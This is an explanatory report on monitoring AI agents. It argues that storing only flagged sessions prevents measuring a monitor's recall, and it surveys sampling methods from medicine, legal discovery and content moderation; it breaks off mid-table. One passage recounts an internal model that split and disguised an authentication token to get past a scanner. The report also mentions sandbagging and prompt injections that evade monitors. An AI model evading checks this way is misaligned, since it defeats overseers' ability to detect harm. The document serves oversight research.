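# Logging only the agent actions a monitor flags: what is lost, and what to record instead

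## What a monitor sees, what it stores and what people review

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands or send messages. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and deal with customers. The agents sometimes do harm, such as deleting data nobody asked them to delete or using a password they came across. Nobody has time to read everything a large fleet of agents does, so companies use another program, called a monitor, to check the agents' work and flag whatever looks harmful. People then review what it flagged.

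Some of these systems save only the text that the monitor flags and delete the rest once the agent has finished. This practice, called flag-only logging, needs little storage and keeps less of users' private material, but anyone who later wants to know how good the monitor is can examine only the text it flagged.

An *action* is one step in which an agent interacts with something outside the model, usually through a tool call, which is a request to other software to run a command, open a file or send a message. A *session* is one run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. A *trace* records a session's inputs, actions and results in order, along with the model's reasoning where it is available. The monitor may be a fixed rule, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or a general language model with instructions on what to look for. A *flag* is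 the mark the monitor puts on an action. The alternative to flag-only logging is *full-trace logging*, which stores the trace of every session, flagged or not.

A monitor can judge actions one by one or judge the session as a whole, and the two judgments can differ. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled the token as the program ran, so the scanner never saw the whole token. Each step could look acceptable by itself. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it unfolds.

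### Three choices that look like one

A company that monitors its agents decides what the monitor reads, what the system stores and what a person reviews. These three decisions are easy to confuse because the same flag often determines more than one of them.

Monitors differ in how much they read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, compares three kinds. One reads the inputs and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Another reads the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results but no reasoning. A full-context monitor reads all of these, and OpenAI runs this kind on Astra in production. The choice matters most for subtle cases. OpenAI's tests indicate that a highly destructive action is usually recognizable from the action itself, whereas deliberate underperformance can look just like an honest failure to a monitor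 that doesn't read the reasoning.

How much of a session a monitor can read together also varies. Some requests to OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to access its models, carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor reads each request but cannot join them into a session.

Monitoring leaves no record unless someone arranges to keep one. OpenAI's monitor for outside customers reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and it can pause or end a conversation automatically. It also respects zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after it has processed a request. The system card acknowledges that, as a result, a detailed explanation of why the monitor stopped a conversation is not always available. OpenAI may also have no text with which to check the decision afterwards.

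Between storing everything and storing nothing lie several partial records:

- Some providers keep the verdict without the text. Anthropic has arrangements with some business customers under which it stores no inputs or outputs, except where it must comply with law or combat misuse, but still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.
- The trace may exist in somebody else's hands. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a preview from August, automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or in encrypted storage to which the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.
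- A system can also keep a thin record of every run. Celigo, which sells software for connecting business applications, by default logs which agent ran, which tools it called, whether they succeeded and whether the content passed its checks. Full prompts, outputs and reasoning go into the log only if the customer opts in.

Review is the narrowest of the three choices because people are slow. On the website of CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, one engineering team describes producing a trace for every agent session, with each model call, tool call and handover to a sub-agent, plus timing and cost. Software then checks the finished traces for loops, high costs and tool errors. "Humans review the flags, not every session," the team writes. Reviewers are sent only flagged sessions, as they would be under flag-only logging, but the team can still open an unflagged session if somebody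 asks about it.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging of flagged traffic. No flagged chat reached a reviewer. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could later run its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the affected period. That pass marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. These were chats with contractors, not agent sessions, but the same problem applies to agent logs. If Anthropic had relied on the flags to decide what to store, it would have had no transcripts to review later.

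### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI has disclosed more than most companies about a monitor on real agent work. In March 2026 it described the system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads the full conversation: messages, chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from bespoke or local setups, falls outside its coverage. The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns it a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

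Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behavior on purpose. No real conversation reached the highest level. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is only mildly reassuring, because it tests the monitor against harms that employees happened to notice. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many harms the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

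What the monitor reads and what people review is fairly clear, but what OpenAI stores is much less so. Tarre gives no retention period and does not say whether OpenAI keeps the traces of sessions that the monitor passed. The Astra system card, from September, offers indirect evidence. To predict how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last turn of each. It used tasks whose conversation and workspace it could recover, so someone must have stored them.

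Those tasks probably included unflagged ones. When OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol redid the same turns, only 0.135% of them drew a flag at the two highest severity levels. So OpenAI seems to keep at least some ordinary traces of internal work. The 99.9% figure doesn't show whether it keeps all of them, because it describes how much is read, not how much is stored.

### Logging that waits for a classifier

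The written rules of cloud services that rent out AI models are clear examples of flag-only logging. These rules cover model traffic in general, so they also apply to an agent's session, which reaches the service as a series of requests to a model.

Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, as it stood in November 2026, describes the practice for Google's ordinary models. Automated classifiers look for abuse. If they detect suspicious activity that needs further investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 90 days, and authorized employees may assess the flagged prompts. A flag therefore permits logging but doesn't guarantee it. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. The rule for ordinary models mentions only prompts. An agent's next action appears in the model's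 response, so a log of prompts will omit that action unless a later logged prompt repeats it.

The same page has a different rule for models that Google designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra. For these, the service logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and automated tools search the stored data for abuse. Some customers can get an exemption if the model provider approves.

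AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service, also describes both designs. For OpenAI's models, apart from four open-weight ones, AWS retains only the traffic that a classifier flagged, for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it retains all traffic for the same period, although customers in one enterprise program are exempt until December 31, 2026. AWS staff may review only the flagged part of the Claude traffic.

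Other providers have different rules for storage and review. OpenAI's developer documentation says that its own API generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use by default and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Microsoft stores prompts and responses for the models it sells directly through its Foundry service, but human reviewers may open them only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they belong to a potentially abusive pattern. Automated review stores nothing. For customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft neither stores prompts and responses for human review nor has people review them, though automated checks may continue.

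### What the flags can and cannot measure

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a month. Its monitor flags 2,000 of them, and people review all 2,000 and find that 400 were harmful. Every session belongs in one of four cells, according to whether the monitor flagged it and whether it was harmful. The letter *m* stands for the unknown number of harmful sessions the monitor did not flag.

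| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Under flag-only logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 (caught harms) | 1,600 (false alarms) | 2,000 | Traces survive |
| **Not flagged** | *m* (missed harms) | 998,000 − *m* (rightly passed) | 998,000 | Only the total survives, if somebody counted |

*Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Both numbers come from the top row, so a company with flag-only logging can calculate its precision if reviewers judge correctly and review either all the flags or a representative sample. If they open only the most alarming cases, they learn the precision for those cases alone. The company also has to exclude planted tests from the count, which is one reason nobody can calculate precision from OpenAI's 1,000 or so alerts. A company that keeps the monitor's verdicts without the text can count its 2,000 flags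 but cannot sort them into 400 harmful and 1,600 harmless sessions.

*Recall* is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flagged:

recall = 400 / (400 + *m*)

Calculating recall requires *m*, the number of harmful sessions the monitor did not flag, from the bottom row. If one unflagged session in 10,000 is harmful, *m* is about 100 and recall is 80%. At one in 1,000, *m* is 998 and recall falls to 29%. At one in 100, recall is below 4%. The company holds the same 2,000 records and reports the same 20% precision in all three cases, so it cannot tell from those records whether the monitor catches most harmful sessions or almost none. The usual way to estimate *m* is to have people read a random sample of unflagged sessions, which is possible only if those sessions were stored.

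The company can calculate its false alarm rate quite precisely. The monitor raised 1,600 false alarms in a little under a million harmless sessions, a rate of about 0.16%. Even 10,000 missed harms would barely change that rate, because harmless sessions are so numerous. But harmful sessions are rare, so recall depends almost entirely on the number of missed harms, which the company doesn't know.

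All these figures depend on whether sessions or actions are counted. A harmful session may contain two harmful actions among sixty harmless ones. A monitor that flags only one of the two has caught the session but missed an action, so its recall is higher by session than by action. The 1,000,000 above are sessions, so a company that stores only flagged actions would hold less than the table suggests. It would have a line or two from each of 2,000 sessions, without the steps in between.

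Many monitors give each session a score or grade and flag it if it reaches a set level, called the *threshold*. The threshold determines how many sessions fall in the top row. In OpenAI's test of Astra on past Codex tasks, the monitor graded each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, while the lowest grades mostly cover things like overstated confidence. Counting only level 3 and above, the monitor raised 34 flags in 54,218 tasks. Another 13.62% of the tasks, roughly 7,400, were graded 1 or 2, so flagging from level 1 upwards would have produced more than two hundred times as many flags.

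Lowering the threshold moves sessions from the bottom row of the table to the top. Recall cannot fall as a result. Precision usually does, because the newly flagged sessions scored lower than those already flagged. A session that scored just under the threshold is a *near miss*, and flag-only logging loses it along with the plainly harmless ones.

The company in the example therefore cannot tell how many harms its monitor missed. It also cannot test a lower threshold or a new rule on the sessions the monitor did not flag. And when a flagged action turns out to be part of a longer incident, the company may have no record of the unflagged steps that led to it.

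## Estimating the harms a monitor missed

The company in the example has read all 2,000 flagged sessions and found that 400 were harmful. It still wants to know *m*, the number of harmful sessions among the 998,000 that its monitor passed. *m* can't be estimated from the flagged sessions alone, because a monitor that caught 400 harmful sessions could have missed only a few more or a great many.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reviewing only the items a filter selects cannot give a useful upper limit on how many it missed. The paper is about filters that pick documents for people to read, but the same reasoning applies to a monitor that picks sessions for review. Suppose two companies have the same 2,000 flagged sessions, and each has 998,000 unflagged sessions, which are all harmless at the first company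 and all harmful at the second. Reviewers who read only the flagged sessions reach the same verdicts at both companies, so any method of calculating an upper limit on *m*, the number of harmful sessions missed, from those verdicts gives the same limit at both. To be correct for the second company, that limit has to be 998,000, which is the total number of unflagged sessions and so rules nothing out.

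The proof holds even if the company has stored every unflagged trace, as long as nobody has judged any of them. Full-trace logging is therefore not enough by itself to estimate the missed harms, because somebody would still have to read the stored sessions.

No real monitor misses 998,000 harmful sessions, but common sense isn't enough to determine whether *m* is 100 or 10,000. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) expresses the same result as a range. A human assessor's verdicts on the items that AI agents sent for review determine precision, but recall could be anywhere between a very low minimum and 100%. For this company the minimum is 400/998,400, or 0.04%, and reading the flags more carefully doesn't raise it.

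### Verification bias

Medical researchers have struggled with this problem for decades. After screening, doctors order a definitive test such as a biopsy for some people, but seldom for those whose screening result was normal. If researchers calculate the screening test's accuracy only from people who had both tests, they get a distorted answer, an error called verification bias.

In an invented example from Cronin and Vickers (2008), *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, 500 patients have a scan, and 100 results are abnormal and 400 normal. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal results and find disease in 50. They biopsy 40 of those with normal results and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, so its sensitivity (the medical word for recall) appears to be 91%. But the 5 cases it missed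 were found by biopsying only a tenth of the patients with normal scans.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the rate of disease among the biopsied patients in each group and applies it to the whole group:

- abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 people with disease
- normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 people with disease
- corrected sensitivity: 67/(67 + 50) ≈ 57%

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 because they had worrying symptoms, disease is probably more common among them than among the other 360, and the corrected figure is too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the method for three screening tests. A company with three monitors could likewise calculate a separate rate of harm for each combination of flags, provided it reviewed some sessions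 from every combination, including sessions that no monitor flagged.

Under flag-only logging, the company has reviewed no unflagged sessions, so it cannot apply the correction. Suppose it learns of 10 missed harms by chance, because a customer complains or an engineer notices a missing folder. It then knows of 410 harmful sessions, of which its monitor caught 400, so naive recall is 400/410, or 98%. That figure would be the same whether the monitor had missed only those 10 or had missed 10,000 and nobody had noticed the rest.

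The correction of Begg and Greenes can't fix this figure. All 10 of the unflagged sessions that anyone checked were harmful, so applying that 10/10 rate to the rest would imply that all 998,000 unflagged sessions were harmful. This estimate is absurd because people reported those 10 sessions precisely for being harmful. To get a sensible estimate, the company has to choose which unflagged sessions to check without knowing how they turned out.

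Even with a well-chosen sample, a few missed cases can change the estimate substantially. In the scan example, corrected sensitivity is 77% with two missed cases among the 40 biopsies, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. Dannecker and colleagues had tested self-collected swabs as a screen for cervical cancer and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because they found no missed cases among the women whom doctors examined further. One missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. Screening programs are designed to miss few cases, and good monitors also miss few, so estimates of their sensitivity have this weakness.

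### Reviewing a random sample

Suppose the company stored everything and has reviewers read 3,000 unflagged sessions, drawn at random from the 998,000. They find no harm.

That result doesn't mean *m* is zero. If a share *p* of unflagged sessions is harmful, one random session is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random sessions are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The conventional upper limit is the value of *p* at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

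(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after *n* random checks with no event, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 reviews the limit is 0.1%, or 998 of the 998,000 sessions. Recall could therefore be as low as 400/1,398, or 29%, even though none of the 3,000 reviewed sessions contained a harm.

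*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a safety evaluation of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, applies the rule to real traffic. Clinicians blindly reviewed 600 random conversations, looking for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury where neither the chatbot nor its safety classifier had offered crisis resources. They found no such failures, so the upper limit was 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations, which still allows 100 failures in every 20,000. Setting a limit on the share of at-risk users whom the system failed would also require knowing how many users were at risk.

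Now suppose the reviewers find three harmful sessions in their 3,000. The best estimate of the rate is 3/3,000, so the best estimate of *m* is 998, which was close to the worst case when the reviewers found none. The 95% interval is wide, running from roughly 200 missed harms (66% recall) to roughly 2,900 (12% recall).

That interval comes from exact binomial probabilities. The textbook shortcut, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, would give a range from −130 to about 2,130, but the number of missed harms can't be negative. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) addresses this kind of problem in document searches, where people often reported recall as one number even though it could vary widely between samples by chance.

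To show that the monitor catches at least 80% of harms, the company has to show that the monitor missed no more than 100. By the rule of three, this takes *n* = 3 × 998,000/100, or about 30,000 reviews, none of which finds a harm. A plan that allows for one harm in the sample needs about 47,000 reviews.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any audit that can reliably rule out *m* missed items has to inspect on the order of *N*/*m* unflagged items, where *N* is the size of the unflagged pool. This is true even if the auditors choose each item based on what they've already seen and also read every flagged item. Random sampling comes within a constant factor of this minimum.

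A good monitor can also fail such a test. If it missed 50 harms, its recall is 89%, yet a sample of 30,000 has only about a 22% chance of containing none of them. With 10 missed harms, the chance is about 74%. So a company that requires a sample with no missed harms will often be unable to show that a monitor has 80% recall, even when it does. A failed test means only that the sample didn't provide enough evidence of 80% recall.

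The company could spread the 30,000 reviews over ten months, reading 3,000 a month, and pool the results to estimate average recall over the period. Pooling makes less sense if the company changes the monitor during that time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the filter to stay fixed until the auditors have read their sample. If engineers use the three finds to write a new rule, those 3,000 sessions will overstate the new monitor's recall, and the company will need a fresh sample to measure it.

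### How lawyers check the discard pile

In the discovery stage of American civil lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents the other has requested, and software often picks those documents out of millions. The requesting side has an interest in what the software left out, so lawyers have more practice than most people at sampling rejected items.

An *elusion test* draws a random sample from the documents that the process rejected, and *elusion* is the share of all rejected documents that were relevant. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn lawyers in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* not to read 3% elusion as 97% recall, because recall is the share of relevant documents that the process found. In the agent example, with 998 missed harms, elusion is only 0.1% and recall is 29%.

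For years the customary sample was 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among lawyers. A two-point margin is too wide for rare harms, because 2% of 998,000 is almost 20,000 sessions, fifty times as many as the monitor caught. That margin is the worst case, though. If a sample of 2,399 contained no harms, the rule of three would limit the company's missed harms to about 1,250 and put recall at 24% or more.

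A more careful design comes from a price-fixing case about chicken. In January 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), ordered each side that used such software to check its work with 3,000 random documents:

- 500 that the review had marked relevant
- 500 that human reviewers had marked irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them

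A lawyer who knew the case then had to judge all 3,000 documents in one mixed batch, without being told which pile each came from or what anyone had decided about it earlier. To estimate recall, the parties multiply the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its pile. Say the piles hold 100,000, 100,000 and 1,800,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 450, 10 and 10 relevant ones in their samples. By this estimate, the review found about 90,000 relevant documents, wrongly rejected about 2,000 and never looked at about 9,000. Estimated recall is 90,000/101,000, or 89%.

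The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't treat the number as decisive. The parties also had to consider what the missed documents were, since a few important ones might matter more than thousands of near-duplicates. A company that monitors agents could borrow from the order by having reviewers read flagged and unflagged sessions mixed together, without the monitor's verdict, and by treating one missed theft of credentials as more serious than a hundred missed exaggerations.

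Maura Grossman, the special master who supervised discovery in the chicken case, later co-wrote a scathing critique of how the industry uses such samples, *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021). It argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than vendors imply. Such a sample may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. If the reviewers know or can guess how someone coded the documents before, the estimate may be wrong by any amount.

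They also object to measuring only one stage. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers recognize 75% of what remains, overall recall is only 42%. Similarly, if an agent monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions but reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of those, the company catches only 60% of harmful sessions.

Relevant documents are usually far more common than harmful agent sessions. Ahmadia and colleagues give 2% as an example of a low rate of relevant documents. In the agent example, the rate is about 0.14% even with 998 missed harms. A sampling design that works tolerably well in a lawsuit will therefore often produce a sample containing no missed harms when a company applies it to its agents.

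Outsiders may not get to see the results of these tests. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates from an AI tool that decided which of LinkedIn's documents to hand over. The judge refused in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents, 204,444, and not to evidence of a specific deficiency. Such evidence is hard for plaintiffs to get, because the most direct way to find a deficiency is to sample the rejected documents. LinkedIn did have people check samples of each kind of decision the tool made, so somebody probably has a rough idea of the elusion rate.

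### Sampling near misses more heavily

Reviewers who use a simple random sample will mostly read sessions that nobody would suspect. If the monitor gives scores, the company can instead use stratified sampling, which means dividing the unflagged sessions by score and sampling each group at a different rate.

Suppose 18,000 of the unflagged sessions were near misses and the other 980,000 scored low. The company can again review 3,000 sessions. It reads 1,000 near misses and finds 10 harmful ones, and reads 2,000 low-scoring sessions and finds none.

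| | Sessions | Reviewed | Harmful | Each review stands for | Estimated missed harms | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near misses** | 18,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 18 sessions | 180 | about 90 to 330 |
| **Low scorers** | 980,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 490 sessions | 0 | 0 to about 1,470 |

To combine the groups, the company weights each harmful session it finds by one divided by that session's chance of being sampled. A near miss had a 1 in 18 chance, so each harmful one counts as 18. A harmful low scorer, with a 1 in 490 chance, would count as 490. Without the weights, the company would take 10 harmful sessions in 3,000 and estimate about 3,300 missed harms in the unflagged pool. That estimate would be too high because near misses make up a third of the sample but less than 2% of the pool.

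Reviewers found harm only among the near misses, but most of the uncertainty comes from the low scorers. If no low scorers are harmful, *m* is about 180 and recall is 69%. If 1,470 of them are harmful, recall is about 20%. If reviewers had found one harmful session in the sample of low scorers, it would have added 490 to the estimate of *m* and lowered recall from 69% to 37%.

This affects which sessions the company should review next. If it reviews 1,000 more near misses and keeps finding harm at the same rate, the range for that group narrows from about 90–330 to about 110–280. If it instead reviews 1,000 more low scorers and again finds nothing, the upper limit for that group falls from 1,470 to 980. Some near misses are harmful and can show engineers what the monitor overlooks, and a company would also study near misses before changing the threshold. But a firm lower limit on recall requires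 reviewing many low scorers.

Stratifying has a drawback here too. If the company had spread its 3,000 reviews evenly across the pool, about 2,950 would have gone to low scorers, and finding no harms among them would have put the upper bound for that group at roughly 1,000 missed harms instead of 1,470. But the pool held only 180 harmful near misses, so an even sample would have contained at most one and probably none. The company would have learned almost nothing about them.

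### Pinterest's daily sample of what users saw

Social media platforms face a similar problem with posts that break their rules. Counts of removals or user complaints include only the violations that somebody caught. Some platforms therefore measure *prevalence*, the share of all views that went to violating content. A post that moderators block before anyone sees it has no views, so prevalence reflects what got past them.

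*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has measured prevalence every day for over a year. Each day the system draws a random sample of the posts that people viewed, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model then labels the sampled posts. To estimate prevalence, the system divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection, which is the same correction that the weights of 18 and 490 make above. The risk score affects how likely a post is to be sampled, but not whether it counts as a violation.

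The formula adds a small constant to every risk score, which gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection. This matters a great deal because weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of selection. Flag-only logging is the extreme case, in which every session below the threshold has a zero chance of being recorded.

Pinterest's typical samples in three policy areas are 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day. When it used the risk score, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11.4 times as high as when it sampled by views alone. With samples of this size, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. The system also stores how each post's views divide up by country, age of content and part of the site, so Pinterest can use one sample to answer many questions. A company with agents could do the same by customer, tool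 or type of task.

Relying more heavily on the score when sampling can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting the sample by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample heavily on risky posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scoring posts then carried such large weights that the estimate varied widely depending on which ones were drawn.

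Pinterest can afford these samples because a language model does most of the labeling, at about 5% of the cost of human review. Before launching a measurement, the company compares the model's results with the majority votes of three human reviewers, and people keep checking a random part of the daily sample afterwards. The labeling model is also separate from the models that enforce the rules. This separation would matter at least as much for agents, because a monitor used to review sessions it had already passed would mostly give the same answers, including the same mistakes.

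### When reviewers make mistakes

So far the example has assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they wrongly call 0.1% of harmless sessions harmful. Even this low error rate would produce three false finds, on average, in 3,000 harmless sessions. The company would then estimate 998 missed harms even if there were none.

Dobi and colleagues give the general formula. If *θ* is the true rate of violations, *r* is the share of violations that the labeler recognizes and *f* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks, the measured rate is

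measured rate = *r* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

When violations are rare, the second term can be as large as the first. With a true rate of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the items labeled as violations are false positives. Missing a tenth of the real violations distorts the estimate much less, lowering it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

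If the company knows both error rates, it can turn the formula round. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*θ* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers mark 6 of 3,000 unflagged sessions as harmful. That rate, 0.2%, would mean about 2,000 missed harms in a million unflagged sessions. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless sessions (*f*) and catch 90% of harmful ones (*r*), the corrected estimate is about 1,110. If *f* is 0.15%, it's about 555. The estimate therefore depends heavily on *f*, which is hard to measure. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 0.1%, reviewers would have to judge about 3,000 sessions known to be harmless without marking any as harmful.

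It usually takes less work to have someone else check the finds, because there are only a handful and a second expert can read six sessions in an afternoon. Pinterest does something similar when prevalence suddenly rises. It labels the same posts again and sends the most influential finds to specialists, who report that most false positives are close to what the policy forbids. Reviewers of agent sessions can expect to argue over similar cases, such as whether an agent that deleted an old backup was careless or doing its job.

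Having a second reviewer check only the sessions marked harmful does not catch harmful sessions that the first reviewer marked harmless. If reviewers recognize only two-thirds of harmful sessions, a sample of 3,000 in which they find no harm allows up to about 1,500 missed harms, compared with 998 if they recognize every harmful session. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume in their basic guarantees that reviewers make no errors, but they extend one guarantee to reviewers who recognize at least a known share of the relevant items. Reviewers of agent sessions may recognize only a small share of some kinds of harm, such as deliberately poor work.

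### Second detectors, planted cases and staff reports

Random samples take a lot of work, so companies look for substitutes. One is to run a second monitor and see how much its flags overlap with the first monitor's. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch more. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

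Suppose a second monitor, working independently of the first, catches 300 harmful sessions. The first monitor also caught 240 of these. It therefore caught 80% of the second monitor's finds, which suggests that its recall is about 80%. In full, the number of harms that both monitors missed is

(first only × second only)/both = (160 × 60)/240 = 40

In that case, the first monitor missed those 40 plus the 60 that only the second monitor found. Unlike the other estimates here, this estimate is possible under flag-only logging, provided both monitors run while the agents work, reviewers read both sets of flags, and the system records which monitor raised each flag.

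The estimate depends on the monitors making unrelated mistakes, and Chang and Zhang give good reason to doubt this. AI models of similar design tend to make the same mistakes. If both monitors miss deliberately poor work, 500 such sessions could exist without changing any of the counts, and the first monitor's recall would be 40%, not 80%. As long as the monitors tend to catch the same harms, the method gives only an upper limit on recall, so it can show that a monitor is bad but not that it is good.

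A lower bound on the number missed can still be useful. In an example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers each nominate papers from 1,000 submissions to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200 papers nominated by at least one of them. The reviewers' accepted nominations overlap very little. If an acceptable paper nominated by one reviewer is more likely to be nominated by the others, this small overlap implies that the reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so their recall is at most 44%. Without the overlap data, recall could have been as high as 100%.

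The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor specializes in deleted files and the other in leaked passwords, they'll rarely catch the same session. With 400 and 300 catches and an overlap of 10, the formula estimates that both missed more than 11,000 harms, simply because they detect different things. In that case, Chang and Zhang advise using the method only within a specialism. To get a figure without such assumptions, they recommend taking a random sample of what the reviewers didn't nominate.

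Another substitute is to plant test cases. A company runs sessions it knows to be harmful past the monitor and counts how many the monitor flags. This doesn't require users' data or depend on happening to find a real harm that the monitor missed, and it can test for harms that have never happened in real work. If the monitor used to flag 90 of 100 planted cases and suddenly flags 20, something has broken.

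But planted cases measure recall only on the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on about 6,200 agent traces built for the purpose. In some, a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In others, the agent meets a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in an email or other tool result. A monitor's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful trace as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the split requests and 0.99 on the injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on the injections, where guessing would score 0.5.

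A company that planted only split requests could badly misjudge a monitor that has to catch injections. Pramod and colleagues expect their benchmark to overstate real safety, because real adversaries can always invent new attacks. Misuse is also far more common in the benchmark than in real traffic, so its harmful traces can't be used to estimate how many harms to expect. Planted cases show which kinds of harm the monitor recognizes, and they work best alongside a random sample, which can be used to estimate how much harm gets past it.

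The easiest substitute is to wait for people to complain. OpenAI used this kind of test when it said that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported. One reader objected that employee reports are a low bar and asked how the monitor handles attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher replied that the model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor should currently be able to spot the planning in the model's reasoning. This argument about how today's models behave may well be right, but it doesn't measure the monitor's recall.

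Capture-recapture treats the employees as the second detector. The monitor caught every harm they found, so the formula gives a recall of 100%. But a monitor is likely to catch the conspicuous harms that employees notice, so this figure is only an upper limit, and an uninformative one because recall can't exceed 100%.

People in other fields also distrust voluntary reports as a measure of frequency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that regulatory guidance advises companies against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. It recommends the rule of three instead for side effects that never appeared in trials. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

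A report of harm from an action the monitor passed is still valuable because it proves that the monitor missed something. If the system stored the session, engineers can read the trace and find out why.

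## Adjusting rules and thresholds when only flags are stored

Once engineers know why the monitor missed something, they might lower its threshold, write a new rule or retrain it on new examples. Before they do, they need to know how many more harms the change would catch and how many more harmless sessions people would have to read. If the company stores only flags, engineers can work this out for changes that make the monitor flag less, but not for changes that make it flag more.

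Suppose the monitor in the example scores each session from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more. The top three rows of this table come from the 2,000 flags that people reviewed. The bottom two come from the stratified sample of unflagged sessions, which the company could draw only because it had stored those sessions.

| Score | Sessions a month | Harmful | Sessions read per harm found |
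|---|---|---|---|
| **90–100** | 500 | 300 | about 2 |
| **80–89** | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
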